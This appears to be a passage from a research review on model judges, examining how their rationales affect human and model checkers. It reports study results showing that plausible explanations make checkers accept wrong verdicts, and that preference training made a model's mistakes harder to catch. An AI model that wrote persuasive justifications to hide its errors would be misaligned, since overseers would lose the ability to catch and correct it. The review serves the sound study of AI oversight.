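Tu and colleagues then edited the reasoning to find out what the judges were responding to. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, to disrupt its fluency. They replaced these with false statements, such as that the orbit takes 100 days, to make the reasoning less factual. The table shows the percentage of all answers that each judge passed when the statements came at the start of the reasoning. In this test, 44.8% of the answers were right.

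| Judge | Answer alone | Original reasoning | True statements added | False statements added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Inserting true statements that broke the flow of the reasoning affected Qwen3-8B and the two strong judges more than making those statements false did. Replacing one true statement with a false one lowered GPT-4o's pass rate from 18.4% to 13.4%, but adding more false ones had no consistent effect. The same insertions lowered pass rates less at the end of the reasoning. With true statements there, the pass rate was 86.0% for Qwen3-8B and 39.2% for GPT-4o.

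A lower pass rate doesn't mean that a judge caught more mistakes. DeepSeek passed 1% of the answers after the researchers inserted the true statements, so it must have rejected nearly all the correct ones. The statements had nothing to do with the answers, so the judges were reacting to the quality of the reasoning instead of checking whether the answer was right. "Fluency" also doesn't describe the change well, because a remark about the number of bones in the human body, in the middle of a question about Toyota, is odd in a way that clumsy writing isn't.

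#### From answers to verdicts

Tu and colleagues studied reasons for an answer, not a judge's reasons for its verdict. But a verdict is also an answer to a question, such as which of two essays is better, so a second model that reads the rationale to check the verdict has much the same task as the judges in that study. A fluent rationale could therefore persuade the second model to accept a wrong verdict, especially if the first judge writes as well as DeepSeek.

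It is much less clear how large the effect would be. The judges in this study had to remember the facts about Toyota's history or take them on trust. A reader who has both essays can check the claims in a rationale for preferring one of them, such as a claim that the second cites no sources. The judges also had to answer at once, without writing any reasoning, and might have been harder to mislead if they had been allowed to check.

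### When the evidence is in view

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had fourteen models judge answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. The judges always saw the same image, question and answer, and only the explanation changed. They rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average without an explanation, and 29.7% when given a plain justification of the answer. Arguments written with deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect.

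The judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. To find out whether they had become worse at telling right from wrong or just readier to accept, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates the two. If W is the share of wrong answers rejected and R the share of right answers rejected, then

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the judge tells right from wrong better, and a lower c means that it accepts more readily. Without an explanation, the average rates give d′ = z(0.424) − z(0.233) = −0.19 + 0.73 = 0.54. With a plain justification d′ is 0.61, hardly different, but c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations mostly made the judges more willing to say yes.

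Explanations barely changed overall accuracy. Of the 96 wrong answers in the test, the average judge caught about 41 without an explanation and 29 with one. But it also accepted 73 of the 84 right answers with an explanation, up from 64, so its total fell only from about 105 correct judgments to 102. Anyone who measured accuracy alone would conclude that explanations were nearly harmless, even though the average judge missed 12 more errors with them.

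Two control tests suggest that the content of the explanation mattered. Generic text with no information about the question made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made all 14 stricter. Two models were exceptions to the main result. Gemini 3.1 Pro barely responded to the explanations, and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones when it had them. But Luna accepted more wrong answers with explanations on a second set of images, so its resistance may not be general.

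Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that detailed explanations can instead lead models to reject good answers. Five models checked an assistant's recommendations, such as the best French restaurant in Nashville on a budget, against a set of customer reviews. The assistant's account of its work ranged from nothing to a long walkthrough. In the flawed versions, one review contradicted the recommendation, and the long walkthrough falsely claimed that the assistant had verified the requirement the recommendation failed to meet. The models caught at least 99% of the flawed recommendations however detailed the account was. But they wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones when there was no account and 60% when there was a detailed one. Two Claude models changed little, while Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to 96%.

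The results may differ because some judges could read the evidence better than others. The image judges answered only about half of the underlying questions correctly themselves, so they had reason to rely on the text. The restaurant reviews were short and plain, and the prompt warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong. A long account then gave a suspicious judge more claims that it could not confirm. The study had only 19 tasks and its errors were easy to see, so it doesn't show that models would notice a well-hidden mistake.

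### People checking a model judge

The most direct test of people overseeing a model judge is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. The judge searched the web and rated whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. Before each verdict, it listed the factual claims in the sentence, selected quotations from websites, and explained what the quotations showed. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed on the verdict as its confidence.

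The judge was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right on 60.5%, and people did better. The researchers compared ten groups of about 72 people on those sentences, showing each group different parts of the judge's output. The table gives the percentage of sentences that people rated correctly.

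| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Judge was right | Judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the judge | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row, since the judge was right on 60.5% of the sentences.) The full rationale helped people a great deal when the judge was right and hurt them about as much when it was wrong, because they followed its wrong advice, which is called over-reliance. Only quotations without the judge's conclusions raised accuracy when the judge was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

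Warnings and bonuses did little to prevent over-reliance on the judge. Every group that got help saw a notice that the material might be misleading. Jain and colleagues also offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay for rating at least 80% of sentences correctly. Among those offered the bonus, people who saw the judge's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse when the judge was wrong.

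In a later round, people working without help had become noticeably better at the task with practice, and quotations no longer improved accuracy. The full output with the confidence score made people less accurate than those without help. An organisation that tests a rationale format on beginners may therefore choose one that makes experienced staff less accurate.

Jain and colleagues also let the judge decide the sentences it was confident about. People rated the rest with the help of quotations, and their ratings were combined by majority vote. Accuracy over all the sentences was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. Some of the gain may come from practice, because the round with quotations ran later and was open to people who had taken part before.

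#### Explanations that do help

Explanations helped people more on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only an AI's prediction agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and corrected it 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With an explanation written by a language model, the figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Explanations written by experts helped less, at 68.3% and 36.2%. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so people can check each step of an explanation against the text, which is rarely possible for claims about the outside world. Even with the language model's explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

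A justification adds little for readers who can work out the answer themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates decide whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. With about 150 judgments in each condition, that gap could easily be chance. When three language models had to judge immediately, the justification raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. But when they could think briefly first, they reached 85.0% without it.

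Training a model on people's preferences between responses can make its mistakes harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues followed one small model through its training and had other models check its answers to school arithmetic problems. When the checkers had accepted a wrong answer without seeing a justification, reading the justification led them to catch the mistake about 72% of the time at one stage of training, but only 60% of the time after the preference training. More capable models also tended to write justifications that were less useful for catching errors. A better model judge might therefore make fewer mistakes but explain them more convincingly.

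### Quotations, criteria and confidence

Quoted evidence has the best support of any format, but people must read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to rely on an AI's verdicts about factual claims. Everyone could open the source documents with one click. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. People relied on wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time with no explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences could be due to chance. But 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Some people seem to have read the explanation instead of checking all the documents.

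Quotations also need labels showing what they describe. When Chen and colleagues labeled each restaurant review with the restaurant's name, the models wrongly rejected fewer good recommendations. For Qwen3-Next-80B, with the most elaborate account, the rate of wrong rejections fell from 96% to 65%. In about 60% of the wrong rejections without labels, the model's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review was about.

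A reader who knows nothing about the subject could catch a model judge's mistake by comparing its verdict with the evidence it listed. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had model judges list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When the evidence was mixed, judges often gave a one-sided verdict anyway, and in most of these cases their own list included evidence against it. (The share was lower for two openly downloadable models, at 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 verdicts.) The study didn't test whether readers notice these mismatches.

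Giving readers a case for each side has had mixed results. Jain and colleagues showed one group two full rationales that argued for opposite verdicts. The group did not over-rely on either, but was no more accurate than people without help, perhaps because it had to read twice as much text. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested a similar remedy for over-reliance, and Jain and colleagues report that it also made people trust correct advice less.

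The evidence that confidence scores help readers know when to be careful is poor. On the 280 hard sentences, the judge's confidence was never above 62%, yet when it was wrong, people who saw its verdict and that low score still did worse than people without help. Some models' stated confidence is almost the same when they are wrong as when they are right. Qwen3-Next-80B's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were more useful, at 66.1 and 79.8. Zhu and colleagues found that adding well-calibrated statements of confidence to justifications did not help readers catch errors, and neither did rewording them. Adding outside information did help, such as the results of a fact-check or disagreements with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

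There is no comparable evidence on whether readers catch more of a judge's mistakes when its rationale goes through short criteria one by one. Instead, Tapwal and colleagues tested whether a list of criteria makes a model judge steadier, and *Through the Judge's Eyes* tested whether a detailed rating guide makes a model judge's scores more like people's.

No experiment seems to have compared how many of a model judge's errors people catch with and without its rationale when it judges essays, peer reviews or pairs of chatbot answers. The closest is Jain and colleagues' work on factual sentences. It reports that people rated about 14 sentences an hour on average across the ten groups, but not how the groups compared, so it doesn't show whether reading reasons saves time. Time matters because people who can read a rationale faster than they can check the work might catch fewer errors per case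 but review many more cases.
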